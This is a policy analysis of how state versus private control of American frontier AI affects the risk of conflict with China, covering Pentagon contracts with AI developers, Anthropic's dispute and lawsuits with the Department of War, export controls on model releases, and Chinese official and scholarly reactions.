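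An official program might also strengthen that belief. A foreign government can dismiss a start-up founder's prediction of superintelligence as salesmanship. But if the US government classifies the work and spends hundreds of billions of dollars on it, foreign officials may conclude that American intelligence agencies expect it to succeed. This is probably the main way state sponsorship would be alarming in itself.

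Tighter security could make a government program more alarming to rivals than private development. Katzke and Futerman point out that if spies can steal a project's research, rivals can keep pace with it, and if they can't, rivals may attack. Weak security at American companies may therefore make them less threatening. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage cites an assessment that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. A well-guarded national project would be much harder for a rival to copy.

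A government-run program might also be easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security to require extreme centralization, which would let an enemy do more damage with a single attack. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller notes that the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

A hypothetical example illustrates how these two effects combine. Suppose a limited attack has a 10% chance of starting a war as bad for the attacker as subjugation. If the rival sees a 10% risk of subjugation from many scattered companies, and an attack would remove 30% of that risk, attacking reduces the risk by only 3 percentage points, less than the 10 points it adds. If a sealed national project raised the risk of subjugation to 20%, and an attack on its few sites would remove 70% of it, the reduction would be 14 points, and attacking would look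 worthwhile.

State control would probably bring more secrecy and concentration, because a government that had just launched a Manhattan Project would be under great pressure to lock it down, as Aschenbrenner and the Harrises recommend. State control doesn't strictly require either, though. A government could spread its work across many sites, and companies could also seal off their laboratories and build at only a few.

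### Would a rival really start a war?

An alarmed rival might still not attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Cyberattacks also might not stop a determined program. Missiles might do more, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over the other's "ostensibly harmless activity".

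Civilian control may lower the risk of war for now, because commercial development gives foreign leaders less reason to think about superintelligence at all. Data centers that serve office workers and students look harmless, and a foreign leader would struggle to justify a war over them. A program that its own government compared to the Manhattan Project would be harder to dismiss as harmless. This effect differs from reassurance in the usual sense because foreign leaders learn nothing about American intentions, and it would end once they took superintelligence seriously.

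Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive lead, as the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They add that a race could increase the chance of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

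In the RAND collection, James Fearon raises a more basic doubt about whether AGI could deliver a decisive lead over a nuclear power. AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the other side's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse as a whole. The defender could also add decoys and hide more weapons.

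Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon also points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though it has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy.

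If Fearon is right, neither a national program nor a private one would justify a preventive war. Fearon's argument seems strong against the claim that AGI would quickly make nuclear weapons useless, but it is weaker as a prediction of what frightened leaders will do. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, correct or not, and Rendall and colleagues add that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis.

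Mueller nevertheless expects deterrence to keep working against large attacks, because a major war would obviously bring heavy losses. Burdette, Mueller and colleagues took a similar view in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Mueller also thinks that China might not want to stop the Americans. It could let them do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and then try to put the technology to better use. That plan would work much better against companies with weak security than against a tightly secured national project.

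Brundage is less confident that deterrence will hold. The Cold War powers had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction and set up ways to communicate. The balance in AI could change within weeks or months, so leaders might feel they had to strike before it was too late. Brundage assumes companies will keep leading AI development, and says the danger could arise whether the AI came from the public or private sector.

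There is little direct evidence on this question. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the side that was behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. But players in a game don't risk their own cities, so they are probably too willing to fight.

Full-scale war over AI therefore seems unlikely while most leaders doubt that superintelligence is close, though a precise estimate of the risk would be rash. Sabotage is more plausible. Mueller notes that the threat of retaliation does little to deter attackers who expect to stay hidden, and that they could steal from a developer, corrupt its software or threaten its staff. They could do this to a company at least as easily as to a guarded national laboratory.

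### Could private control worry a rival more?

A rival might also fear American companies because the US government cannot vouch for what they will do. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is more dangerous than AI's capabilities. Commercial developers do most of the leading work, and their schedules and incentives can differ from their government's. Kreps warns that this could weaken the signals governments send each other, make coordination harder and let a corporate misstep cause an escalation that no government wanted.

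A single state project would at least give a rival one party to bargain with. Suppose Washington negotiates a pause with Beijing and five companies agree to respect it voluntarily. If each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only about 59%, so Beijing could have good reason to doubt the agreement even if it trusted the president completely. An equally reliable government project would have a 90% chance of keeping the pause.

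Competition between companies could also make the race faster and less careful. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks to examine them. Competition among several private firms would do little to reassure a foreign government that feared an uncontrollable AI.

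The companies don't always sound peaceful either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. Rendall and colleagues recount that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that would speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. They also cite research that attributes the story of an AI race with China almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry.

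Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but notes that the US government has fairly little say in the matter. Companies and investors have much to gain from high expectations, which attract money. A government-run program could keep its predictions private.

These arguments show that private development has its own dangers, but not that a national program would remove them. A program based on contracts, like the one Kuiken described, could leave all the companies in business and competing for government money. Even a single national laboratory wouldn't give Beijing one party to bargain with unless Washington also stopped private firms from doing the same work. A government in a race would also face pressure to cut corners, and secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to point out mistakes.

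Executives' talk may also matter less than it seems, because a foreign ministry can discount a chief executive who is trying to raise money more easily than it can ignore a president. But American officials already use the same language. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins, and note that the administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance. If a president describes the companies' work as a national contest, private ownership does little to make that message less alarming.

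The relative openness of private companies should also reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep major breakthroughs public, but warn that a visible commercial industry could help hide military work.

Whether a government program or private development alarms a rival more depends partly on what the rival fears. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI that an American company had built. That doubt would give a government that mainly feared conquest a reason to prefer independent companies. But if Washington can't command the companies, it may not be able to stop them either, so a government that mainly feared runaway AI might prefer a state program, or at least firm state control over developers.

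A government needs authority over its AI companies to promise restraint on their behalf, but the same authority could let it take their models for military use, which could make civilian control less reassuring to rivals. The power to restrain a company is different from the power to use its models, though. A law that capped the size of training runs would let officials stop a company without giving them access to its models. Contracts that put a company's models on military networks would help the armed forces but give Washington no new means of keeping a promise to Beijing.

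## How closely are American frontier developers tied to the military?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. Google adopted a similar ban in 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. It barred the use of its AI for surveillance or for technologies mainly meant to injure people, and dropped the ban in February 2025. No law or contract required either company's ban, so both were free to drop them at any time.

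American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its rules for commercial customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

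### What the Pentagon bought

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The awards were for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for use in a range of military missions.

The contracts involved much more than a sale of software, because all four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included fighting, logistics and intelligence. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing the government.

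The companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The military could give them test data and brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. The companies would brief the military on how well their models worked and what future models might do, and would join it in exercises that simulated real situations. Google would also report on how America's adversaries used AI.

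Under the contracts, the military's briefings could "inform development / release of technologies", so the armed forces could influence what the companies built without giving orders. Customers commonly explain their needs to suppliers, but an outsider can't tell whether the briefings changed the next public model, only a military version, or nothing.

The companies could also influence the military. They agreed to forecast the risks of future AI models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts tend to stress risks that suit the companies, including a supposed AI arms race. If she is right, the contracts gave four companies that profit from an arms race regular opportunities to tell the military that one is under way.

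The Pentagon then moved from prototypes to everyday use. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform for AI models. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements for classified work with companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight companies, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven. The Pentagon said the agreements would help turn the American military into an "AI-first fighting force".

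In a contract for classified networks dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to place its own engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its models. The engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon has a say in how the models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on contract papers that included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. The drafts still suggest what some officials wanted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the department was also starting to deploy frontier models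 tuned for military use. This is close to the hard-to-observe conversion that Hickey described.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

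Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* stresses that the company supported every other lawful national security use.

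Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have done little to reassure a foreign rival. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons would matter more abroad, but Anthropic had already accepted the use of its models in cyber operations and intelligence work, where a frontier model is probably more useful to a military today than in autonomous weapons.

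The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides how the military fights. The administration believed this should be up to the president and the officials he appoints, not technology executives. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. There is a good argument for the administration's view, since a commander can't rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits.

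But Anthropic had no technical way to interfere with the military's use of its models. Once it has delivered a model, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two limits existed only in a contract. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. This lack of control helps Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, but it weakens the hope that private developers will restrain the armed forces. A company in Anthropic's position can still refuse to supply its next model.

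Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the Pentagon would be calling the same company both dangerous and indispensable.

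Hegseth didn't carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it remains unclear whether the law reaches that far. The law might have worked fairly well for models Anthropic had already delivered, because removing a contractual limit takes no engineering. Compulsion would be harder if the government wanted a model to behave differently, because any new training would need engineers who were willing to do it well. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to solve the problem.

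Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

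OpenAI reportedly finalized its deal for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says its contract forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound very similar to what Anthropic had asked for. Perhaps the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public resistance. Or perhaps OpenAI's limits are weaker in practice, as Amodei claimed in a leaked memo that called its safeguards "safety theater". Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor, so he isn't a neutral source. The contract's oversight section might help settle the question, but the government redacted all of it.

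The military kept using Claude after Trump announced the ban. In March, according to the Wall Street Journal, US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. That month, Amodei was also discussing further cooperation on Mythos with White House officials. Foreign observers therefore could not conclude from the public quarrel that the American military had lost Anthropic's models.

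### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The dispute was partly about how far the label extended. Anthropic argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) that the Pentagon's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's announcement was broader and would have stopped defense contractors from buying anything from Anthropic, even for other work.

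The California court suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The judge also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic. The law he had relied on concerns enemies who might sabotage military systems, and the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On the day Anthropic received the letter calling it a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

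That ruling protects a company that speaks out more than one that refuses some military uses of its models. The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and it gave developers no right to keep government business while limiting how the military uses their models. But it did hold that the government can't use this law to turn a contract dispute into a boycott.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon and refused in April to suspend the label under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain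 Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order as attributing the label to a refusal by Anthropic.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld that label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. By then the ruling made little difference to the military's own systems, because the Pentagon already expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as Vincent had reported two weeks earlier.

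Other companies have more reason to worry about the decision. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that more kinds of behavior can now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors don't know where the limits are. CCIA has an interest in sounding alarmed, but a developer that sees a competitor labeled a security risk after a dispute over contract terms will probably think harder before starting its own.

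Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The September decision seems to leave the August ruling against the wider boycott in place, because that ruling rests on a different law.

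### Power over releases

The government's actions in June 2026 concerned who could use new models and affected ordinary customers as well as soldiers. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on July 1, according to an October analysis at Lawfare. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on June 26.

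Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a model, but they can work as a ban on release, because a company with customers all over the world may find it easier to withdraw the model than to check everyone's nationality. The controls don't let officials use a model or tell a company how to build one.

The June executive order lets companies give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It doesn't make the models military property, and safety testing requires early access as much as intelligence work does.

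From abroad, though, early access and the power to delay a release look worse together than either does alone. Early access lets the American government examine a model before foreign analysts can, and officials who can delay the release can extend that head start. Thirty days may be plenty of time to find flaws in a rival's software, if the agencies testing the model are free to use it for that, though it is very little time to build a weapon around the model.

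Much-discussed proposals for the government to own part of the AI companies matter less here. A small holding, such as the 5% that Altman reportedly floated, could give the government a slight reason for restraint, because the public would share the losses if a military takeover drove customers away. If a takeover destroyed $100 billion of a company's value, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, which is little compared with what it might hope to gain from a decisive advantage.

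### How the four companies compare

The table applies Kot's indicators of a firm's ties to the military and the state to the four companies that received awards in 2025. It compares each award's $200 million ceiling with the company's annual revenue, as if the Pentagon spent the whole amount in one year. The revenue figures are approximate and come from company statements and press reports: $350 billion for Google's parent Alphabet in 2024, $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025, $15 billion for SpaceX in 2025, and an annual rate of $14 billion for Anthropic in early 2026.

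| Company | 2025 award ceiling as a share of revenue | Classified work | Former officials in its leadership | Known government influence over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 1.4% | Claude on classified systems until the 2026 phase-out; reported NSA use of Mythos | Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff, joined the board in 2026 | Withdrew two models in June 2026 after an export-control order |
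| Google | About 0.06% | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the board in 2016 | No publicly known restriction |
| OpenAI | About 1.5% | Contract of February 2026, with engineers placed in military commands | Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, joined the board in 2024 | Limited GPT-5.6 to vetted organizations at first |
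| xAI (part of SpaceX) | About 1.3% | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Elon Musk, its founder, advised the White House in 2025 | No publicly known restriction |

None of these awards is large enough to make a company a defense contractor by revenue, as the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor once was. SpaceX is a partial exception because it also earns a lot from launching military satellites. But the award ceilings leave out the later classified agreements and anything the companies sell through other contractors.

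Anthropic's court filings suggest this omission is large. The company said the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the label. So the government's power over a developer depends much less on its Pentagon revenue than on how many of its other customers also want to work with the government.

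Close ties on one indicator also don't imply close ties on another, so a rival that looked only at defense revenue would badly misjudge the four companies' relations with the state. Anthropic refused two military uses and is now shut out of Pentagon contracts, yet it was the company that had to withdraw its best models. Google, which has the smallest military share by far, accepted classified work and has faced no publicly known restriction on a release.

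### Buying models and directing developers

Much of this record is ordinary purchasing. The Pentagon paid for prototypes, set up a platform, chose among competing suppliers and dropped one whose terms it didn't like. An "all lawful uses" clause gives the military more freedom to use a model it has bought, but doesn't let officials control what the company builds next. These purchases make American forces stronger, so a rival has reason to care about them, but governments buy software, trucks and satellite images on similar terms.

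The engineers inside military commands and the exchange of plans are harder to classify, because they don't give officials authority over a company but create working relationships that would make closer control easier later. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the 2025 contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, because both had already agreed to help with "autonomous systems". That term could cover a supply drone as well as a weapon, so the contracts don't prove that the companies were insincere, but they show that both were helping to adapt frontier models to military needs months before the public argument about red lines.

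The June restrictions gave the government real authority over releases, though only for a few weeks in Anthropic's case. The government also tried to gain authority over a company's terms of sale through the boycott and the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The boycott failed in court, at least for now, but its effect on other developers could outlast the order. Nothing on the public record shows the government ordering a company to train a particular model for the military.

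Private developers might still protect a rival if they all refused such an order. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and the Pentagon needs only one of them to agree. If four developers each had a 50% chance of refusing an alarming military project, and decided independently, there would be about a 6% chance that all four would refuse. If fear of being blacklisted lowered each company's chance of refusing to 20%, that figure would fall below 1%.

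A single company's refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon expected to need about seven months, from the end of February to October, to move its classified work off Claude. A delay that long could matter a great deal in a close race, but the military kept using Claude while it looked for replacements, so it gave up very little.

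## How does China read those ties?

Chinese analysts could follow the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies from public sources. The Pentagon announced its agreements, Anthropic published its refusal, and two courts explained their rulings publicly. Outsiders have a much harder time learning what Chinese leaders concluded from these events.

### Whose view counts as China's?

The Chinese assessments that matter most, which intelligence officers and military planners write for the leadership, are secret. Historians can compare Soviet speeches from the early Cold War with Soviet cables, but no such archive is open for today's China. Outsiders have to rely on public material, and its value depends on who wrote it and for whom.

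| Material | Main readers | What outsiders can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by ministries | Foreign governments and the Chinese public | Which complaints the government wants to make | A government can condemn a rival cheaply, whether or not it feels threatened |
| Scholars at state-linked institutes | Officials, foreign experts and readers of state media | Which arguments are respectable in policy circles | Scholars have little freedom to contradict official positions |
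| Military newspapers and journals | Officers and defense researchers | What the armed forces notice and want to build | Authors may play up foreign progress to win support for their own work |
| News commentary and social media | The public and the technology industry | How people outside government see the matter | Censorship, and the appeal of an entertaining story |

Military writing probably deserves the most weight, because officers and engineers write it largely for each other. But a technical article represents only its author's views. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), is closer to official policy. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that analysts treat the newspaper's commentary as an indicator of the official line on doctrine and strategy.

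Ministry statements deserve much less weight. Suppose the Chinese government would be 95% likely to condemn American military AI publicly if it were alarmed, and 80% likely if it weren't. A condemnation should then raise an observer's confidence that Beijing was alarmed from 50% to only about 54%.

Beijing has reasons to complain about these ties even if it isn't worried by them. American officials have long warned other countries that Chinese technology companies must obey their government, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic let Chinese commentators make the same accusation against American companies. Chinese developers also compete for foreign customers, some of whom may prefer models that Washington can't restrict.

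### Two ministries complain

In early March 2026, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about news that the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies about using AI to search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, replied that the US government asks major technology companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets", and that China had raised its concern through multiple channels (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

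MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026), which dates the remarks to March 2, summarizes Mao as accusing Washington of *requiring* companies to serve these aims. A company that agrees to a request is more independent than one that obeys an order, but Mao's complaint applies to both because the American state gets the company's help either way.

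Mao also said that the United States had been attacking China's critical infrastructure, and preparing positions inside it for later use, since before AI was developed. If she meant it, the AI companies were joining a campaign that Beijing already believed was under way. The question she was answering quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who described the plan as a response to China's own behavior. Each government could therefore see its own cyber operations as a response to the other's, which is consistent with the security dilemma.

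The Foreign Ministry was responding to a news report about talks, not contracts, and it may have had no way to check that report. But its concern soon looked better founded. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to help find weaknesses in Chinese networks. It adds that Anthropic had placed software engineers inside the agency to assist. A few months earlier, the company had refused two military uses of its models.

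The Defense Ministry made its own complaint on March 11, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026), the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. He warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to "technological runaway", and that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true. He also said weapons must stay under human control.

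Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) connected the warning to the blacklisting of Anthropic and to the Pentagon's approval of Grok, xAI's model, for classified use. Jiang's reference to dominance is the closest either ministry came to describing the fear of a decisive strategic advantage. But he was criticizing what the American government demanded and how it fought. Nothing in his quoted remarks suggests he would have felt safer if the companies had kept control.

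The Foreign Ministry also argued directly with a company in September 2026, when it rejected a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Spokespeople have to say something when reporters ask, so this is weak evidence that Beijing thinks Amodei makes American policy. It does show that a private developer can cause friction between the two governments even when the Pentagon isn't involved.

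### Scholars on the line between commercial and military AI

In March 2026, two Chinese scholars discussed the Anthropic dispute in *China Daily*, a state newspaper. *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) quotes Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University as warning that forced militarization could increasingly blur the line between the commercial and military sectors, and that existing security reviews might then become purely cosmetic. Jiang evidently thought that the line still existed, which many Chinese commentators would not accept.

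Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, argued that if a government punishes companies for keeping their safeguards, the industry will learn to put contracts first. Sun also pointed out that inspectors can't count AI the way they count weapons, and that commercial confidentiality and national security secrecy keep outsiders from checking how it is used. A private developer working for the military has both trade secrets and state secrets to protect, so private ownership could make its work harder for a rival to verify.

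In June, the Fudan center where Jiang Tianjiao works, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, published a longer analysis by Zhang Aoran. *Drawing the Line* (2026) examines the agreements that put commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks. American press counts of the companies involved differ because the Pentagon first named seven and later added Oracle. Zhang argues that buying from many suppliers weakens each one's ability to enforce its own rules, so the real limits come from procurement terms, access rules and the needs of military operations.

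Zhang's main example is Google's contract. According to news reports, it lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose, but also states that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. It gives Google no power to veto lawful government decisions. Zhang concludes that such company restrictions can work as "soft principles" rather than binding limits, and that other states have few ways to verify how a private company's model is used on a classified network.

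Zhang's analysis is better evidence of informed Chinese opinion than the ministries' statements, partly because Zhang concedes some points. Zhang accepts that companies have no democratic mandate to control military operations and, for lack of evidence, declines to blame AI for the deadly strike on an Iranian school. The analysis also relies heavily on Reuters, American trade publications and the Pentagon's own press releases. In this case, American openness mostly helped a Chinese analyst document how little control the companies had, so openness doesn't automatically reassure rivals.

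Some Chinese authors had reached a darker conclusion before the dispute began. In *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'*, Shi (2025), a lecturer at a provincial Communist Party school, described big technology companies and defense start-ups as part of a possible "new war machine". Shi pointed to the US Army's appointment of four technology leaders as reserve lieutenant colonels in June 2025. Shi saw Silicon Valley as returning to its roots, because military agencies had shaped its technology since the 1950s. Shi acknowledged that these ties had waned after the Cold War but treated that period as an interruption.

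### Did Anthropic's refusal look like independence?

A Chinese observer could have concluded from the dispute that American companies are independent, since Anthropic had said no to the US military. The observer could instead have concluded that the government doesn't allow them to be independent, since it then tried to ruin Anthropic's business.

Some commentators did give Anthropic credit. Wang's *AI Crossroads* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, called the refusal an expression of corporate responsibility. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist news site Guancha, argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, and that Anthropic therefore draws red lines "in both directions", against the Pentagon as well as Chinese companies (translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*).

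Most of the commentary focused on the government's response. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed articles in official, semi-official and social media. Several writers thought the companies had brought the trouble on themselves. They argued that American developers, to win contracts and favorable policies, had told Washington that their technology was vital to national security and had to be protected from China. Amodei, for instance, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A government that accepts such claims, they reasoned, will naturally want control over the technology.

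On this view, a company can decide whether to work for the military, but not what the military does with its product. Some commentators added that Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February by dropping a commitment to pause training when its models reached certain danger thresholds. They took this as a sign that company ethics give way to state priorities. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that national security had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

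The argument is self-serving, since China's own companies have so little room to refuse their government. But much of it seems right, because Anthropic could do little about its models once it had delivered them. It is less convincing about causes. A military would probably want the best AI models even if their makers had never mentioned China.

The Chinese technology press reacted more bluntly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quotes the business site TMTPost as saying that there had never been a "neutral zone" on the way to AGI, and that idealists like Anthropic were bound to be crushed. Eight months earlier, a calmer TMTPost article (Zhang, 2025) covered OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract mostly as business news, part of a contest among technology companies for government work. Two articles from one outlet can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with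 the dispute having changed some minds.

Even a Chinese official who believed that Anthropic was fully independent might not have found this reassuring. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing regards Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. In September 2025, Anthropic restricted Chinese-controlled companies' access to its models. In February 2026, the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon, it accused three Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The Chinese site 36Kr suggested that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help its negotiations with the Pentagon.

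A company's independence from its government reassures a rival state only if the company's leaders want dominance less than the government does. Amodei hopes for a lasting democratic lead, so a Chinese planner could reasonably doubt that a decisive lead would be much safer with Anthropic than with the Pentagon.

Nearly all of this commentary appeared before the courts had decided much. Wang wrote two weeks after a judge suspended the government's measures and reported the injunction accurately, but still presented the case as political power overriding ethics and as an example of how the United States binds private innovation to the state.

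### Was there a working signal to erode?

Chinese officials may have found the distance between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon reassuring until the defense partnerships began. They may also never have seen much distance. If the partnerships changed their view, Chinese experts would have treated American AI companies as separate from the state until about 2024, when Anthropic's models entered classified networks, and would have changed their minds afterwards.

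The best test is AlphaGo, which was about as civilian as frontier AI can be. Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind built it to play the board game Go, and Google hadn't yet begun the drone-footage project for the Pentagon that its employees later protested against. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and, a year later, the world champion Ke Jie at a summit in Wuzhen, China, as Lawfare recounted at the time.

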